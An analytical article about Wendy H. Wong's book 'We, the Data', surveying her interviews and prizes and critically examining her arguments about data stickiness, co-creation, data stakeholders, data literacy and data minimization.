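# Wendy H. Wong's interviews on "We, the Data"

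## The book, its prizes and the record of interviews

Wendy H. Wong is a political scientist at the Okanagan campus of the University of British Columbia (UBC), in Kelowna. MIT Press published her third book, *We, the Data: Human Rights in the Digital Age*, in October 2023. In it she examines how everyday life is recorded en masse as digital data, and argues that human rights should govern this recording by companies and governments. The book won the Balsillie Prize for Public Policy, a Canadian award for non-fiction, in November 2024. Since its publication, Wong has explained its ideas on local and national radio in Canada and on podcasts for engineers, software testers, lawyers, political scientists and readers of literature.

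### From activism to AI

Wong's two earlier books are about non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Both won awards, according to New Books Network's *Wendy H. Wong, "We, the Data"*. *Internal Affairs* is about how the structure of NGOs transforms human rights, and *The Authority Trap*, written with Sarah S. Stroup, is about the strategic choices of international NGOs. In the opening chapter of *We, the Data*, Wong (2023) describes nearly two decades of this research and her dealings with hundreds of current and former activists.

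In *We, the Data* (2023), a written interview from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society at the University of Toronto, Wong gave two reasons for starting to study AI. One was a conversation with a former adviser about what AI was doing to human life. The other was her return from maternity leave, when she began to think about human rights and sharing personal information online. Something about it troubled her, but she could not say what, so she read about AI, "and it scared me." She found that technologists often left out the social and political implications completely. The institute was a friendly interviewer, as it had supported the early drafting of her book while she was one of its research leads.

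In UBC Okanagan News' *UBCO professor's book wins Balsillie Prize for Public Policy* (2024), Wong recalled that social science, and "especially political science", her own field, had been relatively silent about AI systems. She had begun to address the subject some time before the book. The list of media work on her website goes back to a September 2021 podcast on facial recognition and a conference paper from the same year that used the printing press to make sense of data and AI.

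### The argument and its terms

Wong's central term is *datafication*, which in the book means the recording, analysis and archiving of everyday activities as digital data. She defined it slightly more broadly for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, to cover "thoughts" as well as activities and behaviour wherever people use a digital interface. Including thoughts is a more ambitious claim, because a search engine records a query and the company infers the thought behind it.

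Datafication requires two parties. The *data source* is the person whose activity is recorded. The *data collector* is the company, government or other body that decides to record it and then stores or analyses the result.

Wong's opening example is the video doorbell from Ring, a company Amazon bought in 2018. She invents a family, the Madeups, whose teenage sons talk their mother, Claire, into buying one. Claire later counts fifty of them on the ten-minute walk to the grocery store. Everyone who walks that route is a data source for all fifty, including children on their way to school and people who have to walk to public transit. It is less clear who is collecting the data. Ring runs the software, but a householder chose to put up the camera, can set it to catch more of the street, and with a subscription can download the footage and keep it indefinitely. Each household may have a sensible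 reason for its camera, such as parcel theft, but together the cameras produce a record of everyone who passes. Wong wants readers to notice this collective effect of private decisions.

Wong uses her terms less consistently in interviews than in the book. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that a piece of data combines a person acting and "a source wanting to record that behaviour", though the book's term for the second party would be "collector". Her meaning is clear enough from the context, but a listener who first met the idea there could easily reverse the two roles.

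Wong argues that data about people come from holders of human rights, and that collectors should not treat those data as mere objects to sort and pool. She therefore wants society to judge data collection by four values that she finds underneath the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights: autonomy, dignity, equality and community. She also wants the people concerned to act as stakeholders with a say. This is difficult because data about people are "sticky", her word for data that are hard to avoid producing and hard to get rid of, and because large technology companies now make many of the rules. She does not want all collection to stop, since social, economic and political systems depend to some extent on knowing things about people. She also concedes that human rights are "far from a silver bullet".

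After a chapter on concepts, the book covers data rights, facial recognition, what happens to people's data when they die, and the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to govern content on its platforms. It then argues for a human right to data literacy, meaning a basic understanding of how people make and use data, and ends with a chapter on future directions.

Wong calls the book "agenda setting", and her earlier research shows what she means. In her account, new international norms such as the bans on land mines came about because activists put them on the agenda, and activists who work across borders do best when they "keep saying the same thing". Wong does this herself, comparing data to gum on a shoe in the Schwartz Reisman interview, in a podcast for software testers, and in her five-point summary of *We, the Data* for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service.

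### Two prizes

The Balsillie Prize came first in importance, though second in time. The Writers' Trust of Canada presented it at a private dinner in Toronto on 26 November 2024. Thompson (2024), in *'We, the Data' book on mass surveillance wins Balsillie Prize*, reported for the Canadian Press that Wong received $60,000 and the other three finalists $5,000 each. They were:

- Gregor Craigie, for *Our Crumbling Foundation*, on Canada's housing crisis
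- Christopher Pollon, for *Pitfall*, on mining in vulnerable places
- M.G. Vassanji, for *Nowhere, Exactly*, on identity and belonging

Craigie is also a CBC radio host, and had interviewed Wong about her book on his morning programme.

The jurors, Samantha Nutt, Taki Sarantakis and Scott Young, chose the shortlist from 58 titles submitted by 36 publishers. *Wendy H. Wong wins 2024 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy* (2024), in the trade magazine Quill and Quire, also gives the figure of 58. In their citation, which the Writers' Trust published in full, the jurors called the book "eye-opening" and "highly compelling and original". They praised Wong for showing how organisations codify, monitor and track people "in largely unaccountable ways", and for arguing that citizens' rights and democratic freedoms depend on understanding who collects data, how and why. They emphasised legislation to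 protect Canadians, a more national and legal reading of the book than Wong's own, which emphasises global norms and appeals to values.

The prize goes to non-fiction that advances policy debates relevant to Canadians, and the Writers' Trust says it especially values bold books that bring these issues to general readers. The award is therefore decent evidence that Wong's case is clear to non-specialists and that three experienced readers thought it mattered for policy. It is much weaker evidence that her particular claims are correct, such as her account of who makes a piece of data.

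Earlier the same year, the book was shortlisted for the Lionel Gelber Prize, which the University of Toronto's Munk School awards to a work on international affairs written in English. Lionel Gelber Prize's *We, the Data* (2024) confirms that it did not win. It was the only Canadian contender among the five, according to UBC Okanagan News' *UBCO author's book about who owns your data nominated for top prize* (2024). In that article, Wong remarked that nobody writes a book expecting an international jury to pick it out. The university reprinted the remark in December as her response to the Balsillie Prize, but she had originally made it about the Gelber.

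### The record of interviews

Wong's interviews began in the month the book was published, October 2023 according to 49th Shelf's catalogue entry, *We, the Data*. By mid-December she had appeared on ten programmes, five of them CBC morning shows in British Columbia. Two of the ten interviews are available as readable text, and these are the best evidence of how she makes her case aloud.

The longer text is Applause's *Human Rights in the Data Age*, an edited transcript of *Ready, Test, Go.*, a podcast from a software-testing company. Its host, David Carty, mentions that the book came out "earlier this month", so the conversation took place in October, although the episode is dated 16 November. The Creative Process' *Does privacy exist anymore?* is a written version of an interview with Mia Funk and Aaron Goldberg, who ask about President Biden's new executive order on AI, signed on 30 October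 2023. Both interviews therefore took place within weeks of the book's publication, before the reviews and prizes, so they cannot show whether Wong's spoken argument has changed since.

Most of the other programmes are publicly available only as audio with a short description, which gives the host and subject but not what Wong said. Fixing the Future's *Your Life As A Digital Ghost* (2023) is a 26-minute episode from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which had just published an excerpt from the book's chapter on death. The longest is Ideas' *A rallying cry to extend human rights to our data-generating digital selves* (2025), at 54 minutes. The podcast app Metacast advertises a transcript of it, but the episode's page has only the description.

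The same goes for *We, the Data* (Haigh and Priel, 2025), from the book podcast of two Osgoode Hall law professors, and for *Mundane, with Wendy H. Wong* (Hogan, 2026), an episode of *The Data Fix*. The Canadian Defence and Security Network likewise describes its *Battle Rhythm* episode, *Regulating Tech with Dr. Wendy Wong* (CDSN). No readable transcript of *Fixing the Future*, *The House* or *The Data Fix* has been found. The entry for *The House* is the weakest in the table below because it has a month but no confirmed subject.

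The dates up to May 2024 come from Wong's own list, and most of the 2025 dates come from a later part of the list on her website. "Listing" means that the written record contains little more than a title, a date and usually a host.

| Date | Programme and host | Kind | Subject | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Oct 2023 | *Daybreak South*, CBC (Chris Walker) | Regional morning radio | The book | Listing |
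| No separate date | *Daybreak North* (Carolina de Ryk), *On the Island* (Gregor Craigie), *Daybreak Kamloops* (Shelley Joyce), *The Early Edition* (Stephen Quinn), all CBC | Regional morning radio | The book | Listing |
| 16 Oct 2023 | *Chelsea on CHED* (Chelsea Bird, Reid Wilkins) | Talk radio | Who owns data | Listing |
| 18 Oct 2023 | *Fixing the Future*, IEEE Spectrum (Eliza Strickland) | Engineering podcast | Datafication and digital ghosts | Description |
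| 2 Nov 2023 | New Books Network (Lamis Abdelaaty) | Academic podcast | The book | Description |
| 16 Nov 2023 | *Ready, Test, Go.*, Applause (David Carty) | Software-testing podcast | Data rights and business | Edited transcript |
| 15 Dec 2023 | *One Planet Podcast*, The Creative Process (Mia Funk, Aaron Goldberg) | Arts and environment podcast | Privacy, AI, data collection | Written version |
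| 6 Mar 2024 | 630 CHED, Edmonton, and QR, Calgary (Shaye Ganam) | Talk radio | AI's appetite for data | Listing |
| 6 Mar 2024 | *The grftf Podcast* (Misha da Vinci) | Podcast | AI and everyday datafication | Listing |
| 22 May 2024 | *BC Today*, CBC Vancouver | Regional current affairs | AI, ethics and Scarlett Johansson's voice | Listing |
| July 2024 | *The House*, CBC | National political radio | Unconfirmed | None found |
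| 11 Mar 2025 | *Ideas*, CBC | National radio | Human rights and data | Description |
| 17 Apr 2025 | *Beyond Law* (Richard Haigh, Dan Priel) | Law professors' book podcast | The book | Description |
| 15 Oct 2025 | *Getting Lit with Linda* (Linda Morra) | Literature podcast | "Digital Trespassing" | Listing |
| 29 Dec 2025 | *Daybreak South*, CBC (Chris Walker) | Regional morning radio | AI in 2026 | Description |
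| 30 Mar 2026 | *The Data Fix* (Mél Hogan) | Podcast | Datafication and Big Tech | Description |
| 21 Oct 2026 | *Battle Rhythm* (Steve Saideman and Wong) | Defence and security podcast | Regulating technology companies | Description |

The subject of the December 2025 interview comes from the Digital Transparency research cluster, a UBC Okanagan group that Wong co-leads. Another podcast, the Artificiality Institute's *Wendy Wong*, is from when the book was new but has no exact date.

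Wong's only confirmed television appearance was on CBC's *The National* on 23 July 2023, nearly three months before the book came out. The subject was an agreement on AI between the White House and large technology companies. Her website invites visitors to "watch" the *BC Today* interview, which suggests that it was recorded on video, but not necessarily broadcast on television.

Every dated interview up to and including *The House* took place before Wong won the Balsillie Prize, and all those from *Ideas* onward took place after. It is unclear whether the prize led to any of the later invitations. The producers of *Ideas* introduced her as its winner, but she was already a commentator on national television before the book was published. According to an episode list, she also appeared on *Battle Rhythm* with Steve Saideman on 7 November 2024, nineteen days before the award.

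Some later programmes also had less to do with the book. Chris Walker, who had interviewed Wong about it in 2023, interviewed her again two years later about what 2026 might hold for AI. By September 2026, after a former Anthropic employee warned that AI could threaten all human life, the university was offering her to journalists in UBC News' *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* (2026) as an expert on human rights, AI and the governance of big technology companies.

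## Why Wong calls data about people sticky

Wong compares data about people to gum on a shoe. She told David Carty on Applause's podcast that gum is easy to step on without noticing and hard to get off. When the Schwartz Reisman Institute asked her about the word "sticky", she applied the comparison to the whole "world of datafication", which people cannot scrape off and may not want to, because data and AI could improve lives. She hopes only to make data "a little less sticky".

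### The four reasons

Wong gave both interviewers the same four reasons. Data about people mostly record mundane behaviour. Her examples for Carty included waking up, sleeping, taking steps and making typos, which people can't help doing and seldom think worth recording. The data are also linked. Companies buy, sell and pool them, so they end up far from their original dataset and serve quite different purposes. They are also "effectively forever". People who don't know where the copies went "can't verify deletion", so Wong argues that they should assume the copies still exist.

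Finally, data about people are co-created by the source who acts and the collector who records. Wong told the institute that this was "maybe the stickiest of all". She gave co-creation a further sense in her interview with Carty. Many records have several sources, as when a friend posts a photograph of you, and collectors value a record mainly for what they can learn from it about other people like you.

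Step counts were one of Wong's examples, and all four reasons apply to them. Suppose a woman wears a smartwatch on her walk to the bus. The manufacturer's software counts certain wrist movements as steps, so it may miss many of her steps if she pushes a pram with her hands still. The day's total therefore depends partly on her walking and partly on engineers' choices. The watch sends the total to her phone, which sends it to the manufacturer's servers, and if she has joined an insurer's fitness scheme, the insurer gets it too. Later she deletes her history and the app shows an empty chart. She cannot see whether the insurer kept its copy or whether a backup survives, and any average that already included her steps stays the same.

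Her count also helps a company make guesses about people like her. With enough counts from women her age, an analyst can estimate how active another woman of that age is likely to be, even if she has never owned a smartwatch. Wong made the point more generally in a talk at the University of Connecticut on 3 October 2023, where she described how collectors pool small bits of information into archetypes of people and said that insurers treat customers differently on the basis of data (Fitzpatrick, 2023, *Wendy Wong on the decisive democracy of data*).

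### Two claims in one word

Wong calls data about people "sticky" because they are hard to avoid and hard to get rid of. She told Carty that her four reasons explain why data are "really easy to make", but linking and permanence only help explain why data are hard to remove. Mundaneness helps explain why they are easy to make, and co-creation helps explain both, since the collector decides what to record and then holds the copy. Her point that data are "effectively forever" mostly restates the claim that they are hard to remove, and linking is the reason that supports it.

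The argument from mundaneness also has a gap, because people can avoid some recording of their everyday behaviour. The woman has to walk, but she could leave her smartwatch in a drawer. A pedestrian on Claire Madeup's street, however, cannot switch off fifty doorbells. A phone lies somewhere in between, optional in principle but hard to manage without. So everyday behaviour produces unavoidable data only where somebody has decided to record it and left people no practical way out. That makes co-creation the more basic reason, which fits Wong's ranking of it. The gum comparison leaves out co-creation, because people who drop gum are not trying to collect information about those who step in it.

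Both real cases in the book's first chapter are about removing data. Rafaela Aldaco, a single mother of two, had won a place in a housing programme but lost it when she came to collect her key. A background check by the company RentGrow had found a battery conviction from when she was eighteen. The courts had expunged it after she completed community service and probation, but it remained in other databases. She sued RentGrow and lost. Samantha Johnson, looking for a flat in Oregon in 2018, found that an automated report had wrongly attributed burglary, selling meth and much else to her. The software had merged her records with those of five other women, one of whom was in jail at the time. Johnson persuaded a landlord to rent to her.

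Wong uses the contrast to show that stickiness is uneven, and that race, class or occupation can make it worse. When Carty asked her about this, she gave the four reasons but did not address the unevenness, so the book is the better source here. Johnson's case also complicates the theory, because she was not the source of those records in any sense, and they stuck to her only because they were wrongly linked to her.

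### Whether deletion works

"Effectively forever" is too strong if taken literally. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right to erasure. They can require a company to erase data about them when, for instance, it no longer needs the data or they withdraw their consent. The company must also notify anyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations and some research, and the law doesn't cover truly anonymous data.

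California has targeted linking more directly. Under its Delete Act of 2023, the state opened a website in January 2026 where residents can send one deletion request to every registered data broker, a company that sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Since August 2026, brokers have had to retrieve these requests at least every 45 days and act on them, and independent audits start in 2028. The system does not cover the company that collected the data from the person. It also exempts activity covered by federal credit-reporting law, including tenant screening, so it would probably not have helped Aldaco.

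Given these laws, Wong can still make a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss. The woman with the smartwatch cannot look inside a broker's servers, but a regulator or an auditor can do so for her. Wong ignores this kind of verification in her remark to Carty. Her "forever" is best read as advice about what a careful person should assume.

The bankruptcy of 23andMe, a company that sold DNA tests by post, tested that advice. The company filed in March 2025 with data on more than 15 million customers, and a judge allowed it to sell the data (Sherman, 2025, *Bankrupt Genetic Data*). *DNA For Sale* (Kawaguchi and Lee, 2025) reports that about 80% of customers had agreed to let researchers use their de-identified genetic data. California's attorney general urged customers to request deletion (Shelby and Yakout, *The 23andMe Collapse Exposes the Cracks in Genomic Data Governance*). The company's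 interim chief executive told Congress that 1.9 million people had done so by June. Even their data was not completely deleted, because the company's terms allowed it and its laboratories to keep some genetic information to meet legal obligations, and it could not withdraw data from finished studies.

The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's founder and long-time chief executive had created. Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025) accept in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* that customers might be relieved, but warn that there will be more sales of genetic data and that existing laws do not fully protect against misuse. The law professor Ana Santos Rutschman said in Villanova University's *23andMe’s Bankruptcy Exposes Fragility of How Genetic Data is Utilized Beyond Fee-For-Service* that what happens to such data "all depends on the policies of the individual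 companies".

Wong took up the case within days in *The ills of Signal and 23andMe offer chilling lessons*, a column for *The Globe and Mail* dated 1 April 2025. She discussed it alongside that of Michael Waltz, then the US national security advisor, who had mistakenly added a journalist to a Signal group chat about bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen. The messages were set to delete themselves, but she pointed out that a screenshot makes such messages permanent. This illustrates her point about deletion, since the text can survive even when the app works as promised.

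The 23andMe sale is better evidence for Wong's claim that data about people are hard to remove than for her claim that they come from mundane, unavoidable activities. The data passed to a new owner with the rest of the business, but customers had chosen to pay for a kit and post their saliva. The company's surveys come closer to the everyday data Wong has in mind. A customer writing in The Conversation, who was deleting all their data, thought the survey answers were at least as much of a privacy problem as the DNA, particularly if someone combined them with other data such as a dating profile.

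### "My data"

Wong draws her most contentious conclusion from co-creation. She told Carty on Applause's podcast that data about a person need both a source and a collector, so it is inaccurate for that person to call them "my data". She also dislikes the phrase "data rights" because she thinks it turns data into a kind of property and the whole problem into a market relationship. In her view, people's inability to claim money for data is only one part of what has changed. Datafication also affects how people relate to one another socially and politically, which a monthly cheque from Google would not fix.

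The best reply is that people who make something together often own it together. Two songwriters, for example, can share a copyright and each have a claim to royalties. Co-creation therefore rules out sole ownership but not shared ownership. In the book, Wong comes close to granting this when she writes that neither source nor collector has "full claim" on the data, which leaves room for two partial claims. She thinks sources are entitled to a say, but in these interviews she does not explain how to divide the claims, or who should prevail when the walker wants her step count erased and the manufacturer wants to keep it. A technology company could even use her co-creation argument to claim the larger share, on the grounds that it designed the sensor, wrote the software and pays for the servers.

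Wong's point that data are collective could give her a better answer to the case for shared ownership. In October 2023 it was reported that hackers had got into 23andMe accounts, allegedly ones with weak or reused passwords. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, writing in Coast Reporter's *The 23andMe data breach reveals the vulnerabilities of our interconnected data*, took the breach as evidence that anyone's data are bound up with other people's. The company later said the hackers had used about 14,000 accounts to reach information on 6.9 million people, mostly through a feature for finding relatives. Splitting ownership between each customer and the company would do nothing for a cousin who never bought a kit, even though the database partly describes that cousin too. Wong told Carty that data are valuable "in the aggregate", which is the premise this argument needs, but she did not apply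 it to shared ownership and so answers that case only by implication.

Her objection to "data rights" is weaker, because plenty of rights over data have nothing to do with property. Europeans can demand erasure of their data, and patients can often see their medical files, without owning either. Prince (2025) proposes in *Genes For Sale!* that genetic-testing companies should owe their customers honesty, discretion, protection and loyalty, much as a trustee does. Those duties would apply regardless of who owns the genome. They closely resemble what Wong wants, so her real objection seems to be to one commercial way of talking about data rights.

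### Re-creating the dead

Interviewers were most drawn to the book's chapter on what happens to data when people die. Eliza Strickland devoted her episode of Fixing the Future to the prospect of digitally reanimating the dead, and Carty and the hosts from The Creative Process also asked about it. Digital reanimation is an extreme case of stickiness because a company can train a chatbot on the messages and recordings a person left behind, when that person can no longer object.

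Carty asked what protections the dead should have and whether anyone was campaigning for them. Wong replied that there was "not a whole lot in place". Estate lawyers had begun to put "digital assets" into wills, but the documents she had looked at were vague. The phrase could mean the login to an Amazon account or all the data the account had generated. Refusing to pass the assets on would not help much, because companies would still hold what they had collected. She wondered aloud about collecting less data or limiting how long it is kept, then said "I don't know."

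She was right about the safeguards. The EU's data protection regulation does not cover the dead, though member states may make their own rules. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says that providers can use dead people's data "quite freely" to build what it calls ghostbots. It adds that the best people can do is tell their family and friends what they want and hope they comply.

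Wong made her most original point on the subject in her interview with The Creative Process. People choose how to present themselves, she said, and do not talk to the police as they talk to their friends. Someone who rebuilds a person as a chatbot from a lifetime of data takes that choice away. How much of it is lost must depend on what data goes into the chatbot and who gets to talk to it. A chatbot made from a person's letters to a grandchild, for that grandchild to use, would preserve some of that choice.

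A harder example comes from an Arizona courtroom in 2025, where the family of Chris Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead, played an AI-made video in which he appeared to address and forgive his killer. His sister had written the words. The judge praised the video and gave the maximum sentence. Michigan Public (2025) reports that companies are looking for ways to make money from bots that imitate the dead. It also reports a forecast that the digital afterlife industry, which includes these bots and the management of dead people's accounts, will quadruple to nearly $80 billion within a decade.

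There is evidence that AI imitations of the dead comfort some of the living, at least in the moment. In a study described by the University of Colorado Boulder, volunteers chatted with AI versions of dead relatives and friends. One, aged 32, said of her grandmother, "I can see her. I can feel her," and felt she was getting the closure she needed. The study doesn't address Wong's worry, which is about the person being imitated.

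The subject also struck students at the book's Toronto launch in October 2023, where Wong talked with the law professor Anna Su. Of the six undergraduates who gave their reactions in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *A new generation reflects on data and human rights*, five brought up data or re-creation after death. Lola Bjork Zegers found this topic the most compelling part of the discussion. Thishan Sivaneswaran had thought that digital doubles existed only in films, and worried that the rich would use them to carry on as an "untouchable" class. Wong had made a milder point to Carty, that such bots cost money and not everyone can get one. The students were not a random audience, since they were taking a course on technology and human rights, and the institute that published their comments had backed the book.

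One of them, Diana Zhao, also explained stickiness in her own words, as data's "permanence and omnipresence". Her definition did not include co-creation, the reason Wong ranks highest, and she went on to describe data as something that companies control.

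## Data stakeholders instead of data subjects

European data protection law calls the person whom data are about a *data subject*. Wong dislikes the term. She told The Creative Process that "subject" suggests something you can't help having happen to you, and that people are really *data stakeholders*, since nobody can create the data without them. She ended her interview with Applause on the same point: people co-create data and "therefore, we should have a louder voice". With the steps spelled out, her argument runs like this:

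1. Data about people cannot exist without those people.
2. People who help to make something that affects them should have a say in how others make and use it.
3. So people should have a say in how companies and governments collect and use data about them.

In interviews Wong spends nearly all her effort on the first step, that data are co-created, and offers little argument for the second, that people should therefore have a say in them. The second step is plausible, but it needs limits. A burglar who leaves fingerprints on a window helps to make a police record that affects him a great deal, but few people would let him decide whether the police keep it. The say therefore has to be more like a citizen's say in the rules than a veto over each record. Samantha Johnson's case presents the opposite difficulty, because she surely deserved a say in a tenant report made largely from other women's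 records. Her case suggests that being affected matters more than having contributed, which would make co-creation less important to the argument than Wong thinks.

Wong comes closest to defending the second step when she describes her own research to The Creative Process. Before she can interview activists, her university makes her work out what could happen to them if the data leaked, how she will get their consent, and how they can withdraw partway through. So at least one profession already gives a say to the people who supply its data. Her example leaves open whether a company with billions of users owes them the same. Wong also calls the people in such research "human subjects", and universities protect them even though they are called subjects.

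### What the new word adds

A data subject in the European Union is less passive than the name suggests. Besides demanding erasure, she can get a copy of her data, correct mistakes, object to some uses, complain to a regulator and sue for compensation. Being a "stakeholder" carries no such legal rights, so anyone who simply exchanged one status for the other would lose them. In business, the word usually means the staff, suppliers and neighbours whom a company may consult but who, unlike shareholders, have no vote.

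Wong has a partial answer. She told David Carty on the Applause podcast that the EU probably has the most developed rules on data about people, but that such laws rely on individual choice and consent. She added that they leave out de-identified data, which still come from people and include some of the most important data. This complaint is stronger than the one about passivity, but it is slightly too broad, because EU law does cover data that a company could link back to a name with extra information. Still, an insurer could use truly anonymous step counts to set prices for people who walk very little, and nobody would have rights over those counts as a data subject. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, sees broad agreement that current law has failed to protect technology users. She wants democratic institutions to govern data, which is a more specific proposal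 than giving people a louder voice.

Wong is less clear about what makes someone a stakeholder. She told The Creative Process that people already *are* stakeholders. In her summary for the Next Big Idea Club, she urges them to *become* stakeholders by making themselves heard, and says that stakeholders have "skin in the game" and are entitled to speak up. In a Q&A for UBC Okanagan, she said that being a stakeholder means understanding how data affect us and our communities. The most sensible reading is that everybody is already entitled to speak up, but few people have the knowledge or power to use that entitlement.

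### Why billions of stakeholders have so little power

Wong analyses the lack of power most fully in an academic article with Duncan and Lake, *Why data about people are so hard to govern* (2025). They argue that any one data point has a marginal value close to zero, so the person it came from has very little to bargain with.

Suppose a company's app holds step counts for a million people, who average 7,000 steps a day. If a woman who walks 12,000 withdrew her data, the average would fall by about 0.005 of a step. The company would not notice, and she would lose the use of the app. If all million users left, they would ruin the dataset, but each has a reason to stay and let the others give up the app. Political scientists call this a collective action problem.

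The point about marginal value applies to data that a company pools. But one record can matter a great deal when someone is making a decision about one person, as Rafaela Aldaco's expunged conviction did when she tried to collect her key. She had no bargaining power either, because screening companies sell their reports to landlords.

Wong and colleagues add that whoever has the most data can make the most accurate predictions, which tends to leave a few giant companies in charge. They think that private solutions don't work, and that public ones will probably fall short too because companies that dominate the market carry that advantage into politics. They conclude that some form of collective governance is necessary, and examine one private, one public and one collective effort: Apple's "privacy nutrition labels" for apps, the EU's data protection regulation, and the First Nations Information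 Governance Centre in Canada.

The First Nations centre is the most encouraging example for Wong but the hardest to copy. It promotes First Nations' ownership of, control of, access to and physical possession of data about their communities. Ownership is slightly at odds with Wong's objection to "my data", though here the owner is a community. The centre is hard to copy because First Nations had governments and shared identities long before anyone pooled data about them, while people who own the same smartwatch have neither as a group.

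Organising is harder still for groups that exist only in a company's software. Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that people don't choose these groups and usually don't know which ones they are in. The NGOs and movements she used to study all had a common cause. But if an insurer's model groups a man with other people who walk late at night, he can't find the others. Wong replies that data sources in general have common experiences and grievances to draw on. That might be enough for a campaign to change the law, but it helps the late-night walkers less, because they first need somebody to tell them that their group exists. At a January 2025 panel, described in the University of Toronto's *Experts discuss AI, data and human rights at U of T event* (2025), Wong called for more transparency in how companies design and deploy AI. This would help the walkers only if it included telling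 people how a system has classified them.

### Whether individuals must protect themselves

Wong does not put the burden on individuals. She told UBC Okanagan that handing someone pages of terms and conditions is "like passing the buck". She also said that someone who switched off every app would still be only one person and would struggle to live a modern urban life, especially a professional one.

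Some of her listeners understood her differently. After the book's Toronto launch, Lola Bjork Zegers told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that users "need to do more to protect ourselves", and her fellow student Imogen Bechan-Revis thought people should become data literate to reduce their digital footprint. Wong partly encourages this reading, because she also told UBC Okanagan that people who understand data better can have more control.

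Individual caution can help in cases such as the AI doll trend of spring 2025. People uploaded a photograph of themselves to a chatbot, often with details of their job and hobbies, and got back a picture of themselves as a boxed toy. Wendy Wong's website lists a CBC News article about the trend with the reporter Natalie Stechyson, dated 15 April 2025, whose headline calls it "more than harmless fun". Advising people not to take part is more reasonable than advising them to give up their phones, because nobody needs a doll picture to hold down a job.

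### Data literacy

When the Schwartz Reisman Institute asked what would help people see themselves as stakeholders, Wong called data literacy probably the most important large-scale, long-term solution. She means understanding why a smartphone does what it does, rather than how to use it. That includes knowing how people make data, what they choose to record, and how those choices change the result. A data-literate smartwatch owner might suspect that the watch undercounts the steps of anyone pushing a pram, and would know that a chatbot's answers depend on the data its makers chose as well as on the algorithm.

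Wong distinguishes data literacy from expertise. Ordinary literacy, she told Carty on Applause's podcast, is the ability to get everyday things done with confidence, on a similar footing to the person you are dealing with. Data experts can build and analyse large datasets, and she doesn't expect everyone to become one. She worries that a small group who understand data will pull further ahead of everyone else.

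Wong would make data literacy part of the human right to education. In her Next Big Idea Club summary, she wants primary and secondary schools to teach it, and names Estonia as the leader. Because new curricula take years, she wants libraries, which already help people learn to read, to do much of the teaching in the meantime and to get the funding they need for it. She has since taken her ideas to librarians. In 2025, according to her website, she spoke at a Canadian Urban Libraries Council conference in Kelowna, lectured in the British Columbia Library Association's series on AI, and joined a Toronto Public Library panel on ethical AI.

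Literacy alone would not give anyone bargaining power. The woman who walks 12,000 steps could understand every stage of the process, and her count would still be worth almost nothing to the company. Wong made a better case for literacy at the University of Toronto panel, where she said public education can help people press for stronger policies. On this view, literacy works slowly, through politics, and only if enough people care.

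Wong also wants technologists to study social science or the humanities. She told The Creative Process it was "a real travesty" that most people in technology companies have no background in either, and she thinks almost any series of courses in those subjects would teach them to think differently about their effects on people. Elise Corbin, a computer science student at the Toronto launch, took a similar view. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that data literacy matters but "the reverse is equally true": people who can program should learn to ask whether their technology really helps anyone. She suggested at least one ethics course for every computer science undergraduate. Neither she nor Wong offered evidence that such courses change what graduates build once an employer is paying them, and Wong herself says companies collect so much data mostly for profit.

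### Data minimization

Wong's other remedy, *data minimization*, applies directly to companies. She told Carty on Applause's podcast that data-intensive businesses tend to take whatever data they can and think about it later, so they end up with unused data that never had a stated purpose. Under data minimization, a company would decide on the purpose first and collect only what it needed. A smartwatch maker, for example, might leave the step count on the owner's phone and never copy it to a server. Donna Kidwell, who hosted the University of Toronto panel, gave the example of a digital ID on trial in California, which can show a shop that a customer is old enough to buy alcohol without revealing her date of birth. Carty said companies would also save on storage and have less data for intruders to steal, and Wong agreed.

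The rule is already a basic principle of the EU's data protection regulation, and Canada's private-sector privacy law also limits companies to the data they need for purposes they have identified. But companies write the purposes themselves, so a firm that wants more data can describe its purpose more broadly and wait for a regulator to object. Wong would use human rights values to judge what is excessive, which gives the regulator a reason to object but not a precise limit.

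Minimization can also conflict with equality, one of those values. A tester needs data about race to find out whether a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces.

Wong would also make collection more expensive. She told UBC Okanagan that companies with so many highly trained people could surely find another business model. She dislikes the idea of paying people for their data, which "feels wrong, like selling parts of yourself", and would rather users paid for services. If apps cost more, people might keep only those that really benefit them. Meta tried something like this in Europe from November 2023, when it offered Facebook and Instagram without advertising for about €10 a month. Users who didn't pay had to accept personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined the company €200 million because it hadn't offered an equivalent service that used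 less of people's data. Charging people to avoid data collection is also hardest on those with the least money, so Wong's suggestion needs to include some protection for them.

### Superintelligence and "killer robots"

In an interview The Creative Process released in December 2023, the hosts mentioned predictions that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive within a decade. This frightened them "without proper guardrails", and since companies own the technology, they asked what people should do to strengthen control over it. Wong replied that people are data stakeholders, not data subjects, and that giving companies an incentive to collect only the data they need would change how people interact with digital technologies.

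Part of this addresses the hosts' question about the owners of AI, since a public with a real say over those owners could make them slow down or take more care. Wong starts with data because AI needs it, along with computing power and algorithms. As Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute, "if we regulate data, we're effectively regulating algorithms."

Data minimization is a poor way to restrain a superintelligence, however. It limits a company to the data its purpose requires, and a company trying to build an AI that can do anything could claim to need all kinds of data. A ban on hoarding step counts or doorbell footage would hardly slow such a company, because developers train their most capable models largely on text and code, including text written by other models. Collecting less data about people also wouldn't help anyone control a dangerous model that already exists. Someone whose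 main fear was superintelligence would probably start with computing power, since very few firms can make the most advanced chips. Wong prefers to focus on data because, as she said at the University of Toronto panel, data directly affect people's lives. That is a good reason to protect data sources, but it doesn't show that rules about data would restrain a superintelligence.

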